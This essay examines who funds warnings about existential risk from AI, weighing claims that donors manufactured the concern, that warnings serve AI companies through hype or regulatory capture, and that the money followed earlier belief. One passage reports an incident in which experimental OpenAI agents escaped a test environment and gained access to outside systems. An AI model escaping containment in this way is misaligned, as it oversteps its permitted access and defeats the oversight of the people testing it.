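Qm is the part of Abramovitch's formula that matters most for the content of warnings, because it multiplies a video's value by how well its message agrees with the donor's views. He gives the example of a donor who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety and likes the message "pause AI" half as much. A video calling for a pause then gets a Qm of 0.5, which halves its score regardless of how many people watch it or how well it makes its case. A video in favor of building AI as fast as possible gets −1, so each extra viewer counts as a loss. The formula doesn't measure whether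 a message is true, so a video could exaggerate the danger and still get full marks from a donor who liked the exaggeration. Trazzi's own list of criteria, which he was drafting at about the same time, included accuracy.

Abramovitch called Qm perhaps the most subjective of the three weights, invited donors to enter their own values, and wrote that the study should not cause large shifts in funding. Donors have always preferred to pay for messages they agree with, and the formula at least makes them write that preference down. Fundraisers already use some of its language. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promotes a paid programme for twenty people by saying that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing, which it calls "attention arbitrage".

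| Income | Example | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book royalties | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | copies sold, although MIRI recovers its costs before the authors earn anything |
| Salary from a nonprofit | Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI | the continued confidence of a few very large donors |
| Speaking fees | professional speakers | fame, and a message that organisers will invite back |
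| Foundation grant | Transformer | usefulness to decision-makers, within an outlook the funder shares |
| Viewers' donations | *Doom Debates* | the loyalty of committed viewers, above all the richest |
| Sponsors and advertising | *The Cognitive Revolution*, AI Species | long viewing by people whom advertisers want to reach |
| Grants based on viewer-minutes | channels in Abramovitch's study | cheap viewing time, a select audience and agreement with the donor |

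## The view that donors created the concern

Some critics think donors created the public concern about existential risk from AI, rather than just choosing among existing messengers. They say a handful of rich people who feared a speculative danger paid hundreds of organisations to keep warning about it until journalists, politicians and the public were afraid too.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has assembled most of the evidence for this view. She has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a small group of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor.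 Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down and has no real grassroots.

Some of Weiss-Blatt's details are more revealing than the total. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she points out that FLI gave $500,000 to Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The documentary, *The AI Doc*, presents Harris as a moderate between two camps and ends with his appeal to viewers. Its producers have said they chose to cover AI after watching a presentation by Harris. In *2023*, her review of that year for Techdirt, she states that Coefficient supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. The center organised the statement on extinction risk. Her allies also point to grants that pay reporters' salaries, the subject of The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*.

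David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, took up her research in November 2025 and called the network a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks argues that "propaganda money" paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that the campaign worked, he cites a poll in which 83% of people in China but 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that Sacks regards American pessimism as a "self-inflicted injury" in the race with China.

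In her yearly reviews, Weiss-Blatt mostly argues that donors' money won over elites, meaning the AI industry, the press and regulators in Washington, London and Brussels, while Sacks says it changed what ordinary people think. Weiss-Blatt seems to doubt Sacks's claim. One of her newsletter's 2026 headlines was "The Public Isn’t Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for the newsletter. If that headline is right, donors may have bought influence over policy, but they can't have created widespread public fear of extinction, because very little of it exists.

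### How Weiss-Blatt counts the money

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt put the funding for existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. She used effective altruist organisations' websites and two public donation databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Coefficient, with the rest from SFF, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out grants for nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs, which was sensible because she was counting money spent on existential risk.

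A year later her total was $1.6 billion. According to an endnote in her next review, Techdirt's *2024*, about $780 million of this came from Coefficient and $665 million from FLI's sale of cryptocurrency that Buterin had donated. The FLI money makes up about 60% of the increase over her 2023 figure, although Buterin made the gift in 2021 and FLI has passed on little of it in ordinary grants. The $1.6 billion therefore roughly measures the wealth that reached the field, which is much more than the field had spent. Coefficient's share also covers two programmes on global catastrophic risks in general, in addition to its AI programme.

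Her allies have published other totals. David Wojick, an adviser to the campaign group CFACT, uses her list of 36 organisations that together received almost $500 million from Coefficient. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, says a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion. That is well above the $3.5 billion of AI safety grants that Manifund has recorded since 2003, so it must include much other spending. The report also puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes the report as hard to follow and notes that it is largely about political spending by Anthropic and people associated with the company.

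### How money could create a concern

These counts show that money reached organisations, but not how it could have led to public fear. Three well-known works of social theory describe parts of a mechanism that could connect the two.

Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) introduced the term "moral entrepreneur" for someone who campaigns for new rules because they see an evil that existing rules fail to stop. His examples include the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which pushed for the 1937 federal law against marijuana, and the campaigners for Prohibition. He thought such people were usually sincere. But a successful crusade creates jobs and agencies that depend on the problem, and a crusader who wins may go looking for another evil. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a few identifiable people will define the danger, demand rules, staff the bodies that study or enforce them, and be slow to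 announce that the danger has passed. Weiss-Blatt comes close to this idea in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, where she says of some people that "AI panic is their product" and their source of income.

In their resource mobilisation theory, published in 1977, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that societies always contain enough discontent to supply a movement, so a movement's growth depends on whether organisers can obtain money, labour and facilities. They added that organisers may sometimes create the grievance. They expected modern movements to rely on paid staff and outside donors, with few ordinary members. On this theory, the number of groups warning about AI should rise with their donors' wealth, even if neither the danger nor public anger has grown.

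Weiss-Blatt's map fits McCarthy and Zald's account well, but she reports an exception. Stop AI, a protest group near San Francisco with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, has no wealthy backer.

Neither theory explains why the public would believe the organisers. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described one way in 1999, which they called an availability cascade. It starts from a finding in psychology that people judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind. The cascade runs roughly as follows:

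1. Campaigners publicise a vivid danger.
2. People with little information of their own take the talk as evidence and pass it on.
3. Repetition makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems likelier, which produces more talk.
4. Doubters keep quiet to avoid looking ignorant or callous, and opinion appears more united than it is.
5. Politicians respond to the demand for action.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, where they thought public alarm had exceeded the evidence of harm. For AI, their theory predicts that concern will jump suddenly after memorable events and that claims will gain authority as people repeat them.

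Weiss-Blatt's best example of such a claim is Harris's statement to audiences in 2023 that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a project whose funders included Coefficient and SFF. Weiss-Blatt examined the data and found that only 162 people had answered the relevant question, 81 of whom gave a figure of 10% or more. Harris used the result three times in one presentation, then again on a podcast, on NBC and in the *New York Times*.

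However, the claim held up fairly well when AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. An availability cascade can spread a claim that is roughly right, so finding one doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

### Links between groups and coordination

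In October 2026 The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* tried to show that effective altruists had planned that year's campaign to slow AI down. The campaign began in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Employees of AI companies then signed an open letter, and two research groups published an investigation of the incident. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that soon had more than 100 million views.

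Much of the Review's evidence consists of accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, former jobs, a marriage and past relationships, ties that a small field would have with or without a plan. Two of its findings are stronger. Encode AI, which receives money from SFF and FLI, helped to organise the open letter. And the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the warning appeared on an account with no followers, so someone had clearly prepared the announcement. But people often brief a newspaper before announcing news, and the Review gives no evidence that a donor requested or paid for the publicity.

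Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days (Fortune, 2026). If the network could produce 100 million views at will, it would presumably have done so for Sharma. The Hugging Face incident, which happened between the two Anthropic resignations, probably explains more of the difference than any change in funding.

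Polling after Coxon's resignation also looks more like a reaction to events. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year. Kuran and Sunstein's theory predicts a jump like this. But Mowshowitz's title refers to a different process, in which people who already hold an opinion start voicing it when they see others do so. In that case, the publicity revealed existing concern. A sudden rise in the polls is consistent with both processes.

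The groups on Weiss-Blatt's map don't agree on what they want. Her 2024 review contrasts FLI's request for a six-month pause with a later proposal for a 20-year pause. It also lists a Center for AI Safety proposal to ban the release of open-source models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a limit a hundred times lower than another group's. A centrally run campaign would probably have settled on one demand. Most of these groups do want tighter control of AI, but people who fear the same thing would want that even if they had different funders.

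### The gap between China and the United States

Sacks's poll figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford's AI Index used the following year. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and someone could say no because of spam, job losses or cheating in schools without having thought about extinction.

The other countries in the survey fit the theory poorly. Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) were nearly as positive as China, while Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were close to the United States. Sacks himself said in January 2026 that optimism is much lower across Western countries. American donors do fund work abroad, but they are unlikely to have persuaded the Dutch more than the Americans. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, a period that included the open letters and much of the coverage that Weiss-Blatt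 calls panic.

Wealth and experience with AI may explain part of the pattern. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, according to a summary published alongside 404 Media's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. China's government also controls its media, and Ipsos warns that its online samples in China are more urban and educated than the population. A fair test of Sacks's claim would need more than two national figures from a single year, because it would compare changes in opinion in places that received the campaign with changes in similar places that did not.

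### Money for research and money for publicity

Most of the money in Weiss-Blatt's totals did not pay for messages to the public. AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of the attention given to superintelligence, says Coefficient directed $336 million to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient's AI grants, calls public argument a small part of the work needed. He credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who work for years out of public view.

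Weiss-Blatt identifies some large grants for video. She reports that Coefficient gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel that covers many subjects, and $4.3 million to Rational Animations. Abramovitch's study gives a lower figure for Rational Animations, $2.8 million. Even if all the money Weiss-Blatt reports had gone to videos about AI, the two sums would make up only 1.5% of the $780 million. Some research money also contributes to public warnings, so the true share is higher, but the $1.6 billion figure does not measure the size of a publicity campaign.

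Another part of Weiss-Blatt's research is evidence against such a campaign. In an April 2024 article, she collected posts by effective altruists who wanted to attract recruits with global poverty and introduce them to AI risk later. Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Weiss-Blatt calls this a bait-and-switch, and newcomers who had joined to help the poor had reason to feel misled. But it also means that influential members were keeping AI risk out of the movement's publicity in the early years of the funding she counts.

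### Replies from the donors' side

A spokesperson for Coefficient told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. The spokesperson said the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This answers the charge of doom-mongering, but not the question of how much influence a funder of that size has over the debate.

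Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, gave a more direct reply. He called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest and said that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. A University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States supports him. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that respondents worried far more about immediate harms than about existential risk and remained alert to present problems even after reading apocalyptic warnings. If donors' money had created the public's distrust of AI, people would probably worry more about the risks that concern the donors.

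In her newsletter, Weiss-Blatt accepts that talk of extinction failed to move the public, and says campaigners changed their messages as a result. That fits her claim about elites, and it leaves Sacks with little answer to Adelstein. Wojick's answer is that groups sound the alarm to raise money, and that a bigger scare brings in more. MIRI is a counterexample, because its contributions fell between 2021 and 2024 while its warnings reached a far larger audience.

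Other allies blame the donors' philosophy. The blogger DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, argues that people who treat extinction as an almost infinite loss will act on any probability above zero, and would have found another catastrophe to fear if nobody had invented AI. This is a serious objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but many people who warn about AI think the probability is large. The argument also implies that the donors gave because they were already worried, in which case their money spread the concern but didn't create it.

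Adelstein's last point was that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. Some writers who distrust the donors agree. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls much of the thinking around effective altruism absurd and calls it worrying that such thinking is prominent among those warning about AI, but rejects the conclusion that AI is therefore safe.

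## The view that the warnings serve AI companies

Some of the best-known warnings come from people who are building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published four long essays in 2026 on the dangers of advanced AI and how governments should respond. Critics suspect that such warnings help the companies in three different ways. The warnings may advertise a product by making it sound powerful, lead to rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, or draw attention away from the harm that AI already does.

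These charges imply different behavior, though people often treat them as one. A company that uses fear to attract investors doesn't need to frighten voters. A company that wants to burden its rivals needs new laws, while one that wants to distract politicians from present harms hopes to avoid new laws.

### Warnings as advertising

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", a "pitch deck". The essay describes five kinds of danger, including AI systems that act on their own against people, AI-assisted mass destruction and an extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days after it was published, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors who read that a technology is the most consequential in history also learn that it might be worth a great deal, and if Anthropic is the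 responsible developer, they have a reason to prefer it to its rivals. The magazine adds that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who thinks AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

The 17 days between the essay and the funding announcement are weak evidence. Investors rarely settle a deal of that size in under three weeks, so they had probably begun talks before the essay appeared. Coincidence is also quite likely. Amodei's four essays came out in January, June, September and November, and the 17 days after each add up to 68 days, so a funding announcement made on a random date that year would have had about a one in five chance of following an essay that closely.

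A rise in a company's share price on the day of a warning doesn't necessarily mean that the warning caused it. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") says that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and cites a CNBC report that its shares rose 5% on the 30th, the day of Amodei's fourth essay. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says the essay was published on Monday night. If so, regular trading had already ended, and the essay can't have caused the rise.

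Amodei supplies better support for the charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. He presents this as a way to make competitors copy good practices. It also means a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire and sell, and people who believe the product is dangerous value caution more.

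Public fear of AI also hurts the companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites a CNBC report, published before Anthropic's listing, that the company's filing would name a backlash against AI as a business risk. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described AI companies as in "full panic" about public dislike of AI. Warnings may help companies with investors and recruits but hurt them with voters, and a public essay reaches all three groups. The claim that warnings are advertising is therefore more plausible for what executives tell investors than for what they tell the public.

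The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different reply in the autumn of 2026. He asserts that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company using extinction as marketing would not silence its employees on the subject, and that the most worried would not feel they had to resign to speak. He offers little evidence beyond interviews in which former employees were more willing to talk than current ones. Companies also commonly restrict who may speak for them, even about things they want to promote. Not all employees stay silent, either, as Axios reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10% while still working there.

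### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture means bending rules to benefit the firms they should restrain. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle explained one way it happens, using the example of laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians for it, without the two groups ever having to meet. Yandle's model doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

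Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the Baptists and bootleggers model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and freely available models. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the biggest banks had after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He also suspected that some of the Baptists were bootleggers, because somebody paid them to worry. Andreessen has a financial stake too, since strict rules could reduce the value of his firm's investments.

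In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The dispute seems to have begun with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose more about safety (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei published his November 2026 essay, which proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to build the next one. Sacks answered that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

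The point about fixed costs is sound. If audits and reports cost every firm $10 million a year, a firm with revenue of $500 million pays 2% of it, and a firm with $5 billion pays 0.2%. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the plan would apply only to frontier companies, those with the most advanced models. A small business with a custom model would pay nothing. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If lawmakers acted on that worry, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

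Besides raising its rivals' costs, a firm can gain by controlling the body that oversees it. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. In AI, the likely overseers include METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Sacks says it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) has a similar worry about evaluators who work inside a company. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn will eventually apply to join them, and that one who earns the same will be taking money from people invested in Anthropic. The charge of capture can support either more regulation or less, since Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules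 itself and hold companies liable for harm, whereas Sacks wants lighter regulation.

### Who would pay under Anthropic's bill

Yandle's model can be applied to a specific proposal, Anthropic's draft federal bill, which reached some congressional offices in the autumn of 2026. The bill puts into legal language a framework that Anthropic published in June alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under the framework, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the requirements include a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious incidents within 15 days and a contract with at least one independent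 evaluator.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft's limits. The Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. No other federal agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it keeps the framework's thresholds, the costs and gains would probably fall like this:

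| Who | Likely cost | Likely gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-ups below the thresholds | none directly | an exemption that larger rivals lack |
| Firms just above the thresholds | the highest cost relative to revenue | one federal rule in place of several state rules |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | a small share of revenue, and the risk of a blocked model | one federal rule, and a heavier relative burden on the firms just behind them |
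| Meta | a small share of revenue, but possible delays to its downloadable models | one federal rule |
| Outside evaluators | a duty to report imminent risks within 72 hours | customers who must hire them by law |

The firms with most to fear are therefore challengers that have grown past the thresholds but are still far smaller than the leaders. Karpf argues that Anthropic wants the government to require the tests and audits that it already carries out. If he is right, such a requirement would give Anthropic an extra advantage over these challengers. The fixed-cost argument does not fit Meta, which Townhall calls the most exposed competitor, because the same article puts Meta's profit last year at more than $60 billion. Meta could lose if a dispute over safety held up a model it wanted to give away, but the draft sets a high bar for such a delay.

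Sacks complained in October that the threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover far smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The revenue and spending tests would exempt most of them. Lawfare (2025) made the same defense of two earlier state proposals, which covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training. It argued that very few start-ups have that much money and that those that do can afford to write a safety plan. But Anthropic also proposes to review its thresholds every year and eventually base them on what a model can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. That change would have a genuine safety reason, but it could also make Sacks's prediction come true.

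Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers want the same law, but in this case they disagree over Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz attacks the draft mainly for overriding state laws in return for a federal standard he considers weak. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. He added that the draft left state liability law in place. A bootlegger's influence would be easiest to suspect in the override clause, because it saves large developers money and many safety campaigners oppose it.

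In his November essay, Amodei moved closer to the campaigners' position. In passages Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Those positions would cost Anthropic money. Campaigners still want more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, and Amodei opposes a pause. A company facing a possible ban has a selfish reason to propose a milder law, whatever its effect on start-ups.

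A rival proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, puts the heaviest duties on even fewer firms. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed organisation. The LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* estimates that about five companies would qualify. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous commentator amuseonx accepts that the thresholds spare small firms but fears a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations are licensed and each review takes many months, poorer developers may run out of money during a wait that richer ones can survive. This supports the charge of regulatory capture better than the cost of paperwork does, and the bill partly addresses it by requiring a yearly study of whether there are enough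 assessors.

The industry has not acted as if it expects to profit from regulation. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, have funded a political committee that campaigns against strict AI laws. By November 2026 the evidence was more mixed. Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division had also asked for rules or an international agreement. They changed position after months of incidents and public anger, and may have done so out of fear of their own models, of voters or of both.

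### Attention to present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the distraction argument by comparing AI companies to tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the findings that linked smoking to disease. They called for more research rather than denying the findings outright, and this delayed regulation. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies also delay regulation, but by exaggerating future dangers, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology.

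Kayser-Bril's evidence is a change in what politicians talked about. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He also points out that the executives who signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, Elon Musk among them, did not follow it.

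The comparison with tobacco has a weakness: cigarette makers cast doubt on evidence that their product was deadly, whereas AI executives volunteer that theirs might be. Kayser-Bril partly concedes this by calling the AI strategy "radically new", and he notes that even the nuclear industry never tried it. Such warnings would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians may regulate everything. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 after the warnings he describes, still included rules on discrimination and deepfakes.

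In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from these premises, so they ask whether each effect exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone.

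Risto Uuk and his co-authors accept that investment in AI and warnings about it grew together. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. A simpler explanation, they argue, is that ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting boom worried more people. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Their reasoning also weakens the charge that the warnings are advertising, but doesn't refute it, because a warning could still help one company raise money even if ChatGPT set off the wider boom. Uuk, the paper's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which itself issues such warnings.

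They reject most of the other effects as well. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually while playing down risks, so their prominence probably comes from wealth and power. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. Their claim that companies rarely frame discussion around the future is less convincing now, given Amodei's essays. On the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another, which is consistent with the Zurich survey experiment. They accept that there are some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

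In Colorado, companies did weaken a law on present harms. The state passed the law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in jobs, housing, healthcare and insurance. In May 2026 its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, presented a much narrower replacement and blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice had also challenged the law in court. Musk is a good example of the inconsistency Kayser-Bril describes, since he has warned about the loss of civilisation while his company fought a rule against bias. But opponents weakened the law through lobbying and a lawsuit, and did not need to talk about extinction to do so.

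### Telling a sales pitch from a sincere warning

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic. "He is not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf writes. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so evidence that it is profitable does not show why someone gave it. More useful evidence comes from cases where sincerity and profit would lead a company to act differently.

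Sacks proposed such a test in September 2026. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company had at that time named a model it would delay. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. That partly meets the test, but Anthropic had released two new models the same month, and Amodei described its voluntary steps as experiments. Whether or not the companies slowed down, Sacks could attribute their choice to self-interest. He had also written that slowing down was simply good business, because customers want reliable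 products and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits.

A longer delay would be more informative, but a company has a reason to avoid delaying alone. Townhall puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If Anthropic observed a 90-day wait and Meta did not, Anthropic could lose up to three-quarters of that lead. A law that made both wait would slow everyone and preserve the lead, so a company would want it whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead. Support for a general slowdown therefore reveals little about motive. Anthropic would reveal more by supporting rules that hurt it more than its rivals, such as a wait that applied only to the leading developer.

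Another test of sincerity is whether a company publishes reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones, for example if Anthropic's research made some catastrophe look much less likely. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "also turn up evidence of a lack of danger", a line that Lawfare quotes with approval. Researchers could test the charge that the warnings are advertising by showing investors the same company's accounts with and without a warning about extinction, and comparing what they would pay for its shares.

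The most direct evidence would be private messages in which AI executives who warn of catastrophe tell one another that they don't believe it. Lawsuits uncovered comparable records at tobacco companies, whose executives had privately accepted findings they disputed in public. Reporting on AI companies so far suggests the opposite. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. But those are the views of staff, while the executives write the essays and raise the money.

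## The view that the money followed the belief

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in his resignation warning that AI executives try to sound sensible in the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the passage and his insistence that the warnings are not a marketing stunt. Coxon gave up his job to say this, but he named no executives, so outsiders have only his word for it.

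Defenders of the warnings go further than Coxon. They say that the fear is decades older than the money, that donors gave because the arguments had already convinced them, and that finding out who paid for an argument doesn't refute it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a weaker argument than the one about dates in a footnote to *AI Risk Skepticism*. They argue that AI safety can't be much of a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if the problem turned out to be easy and every safety researcher lost their job. But that outcome would be bad for the researchers, so it has no bearing on whether they want the money.

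### Which came first

| Year | Belief | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good writes that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it stays controllable | no known donor |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicts that superhuman machines will end the human era | no known donor |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds his institute to speed up AI | Brian and Sabine Atkins fund it |
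| 2005–06 | The institute turns to the dangers of AI and starts a conference | Peter Thiel, an investor, helps to pay for the conference |
| 2011 | The institute works out of four apartments in Berkeley | its revenue is about $0.9 million |
| 2014 | The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | the two largest groups have about $1.1 million a year each |
| 2015 | AI researchers sign an FLI open letter on keeping AI beneficial | Elon Musk gives FLI $10 million, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adds about $1.2 million |
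| 2021 | MIRI is still mainly a research group | Buterin gives FLI about $665 million, and MIRI receives $25.8 million |

Good and Vinge had no AI safety donors to please, so donors can't have invented the idea of existential risk from AI. The Atkinses were not paying for warnings either, since the institute they funded planned to build AI quickly. When the institute turned to the risks instead, most AI scientists ignored the subject. But work on the subject had rich backers almost from the start, and was poorly funded only by later standards.

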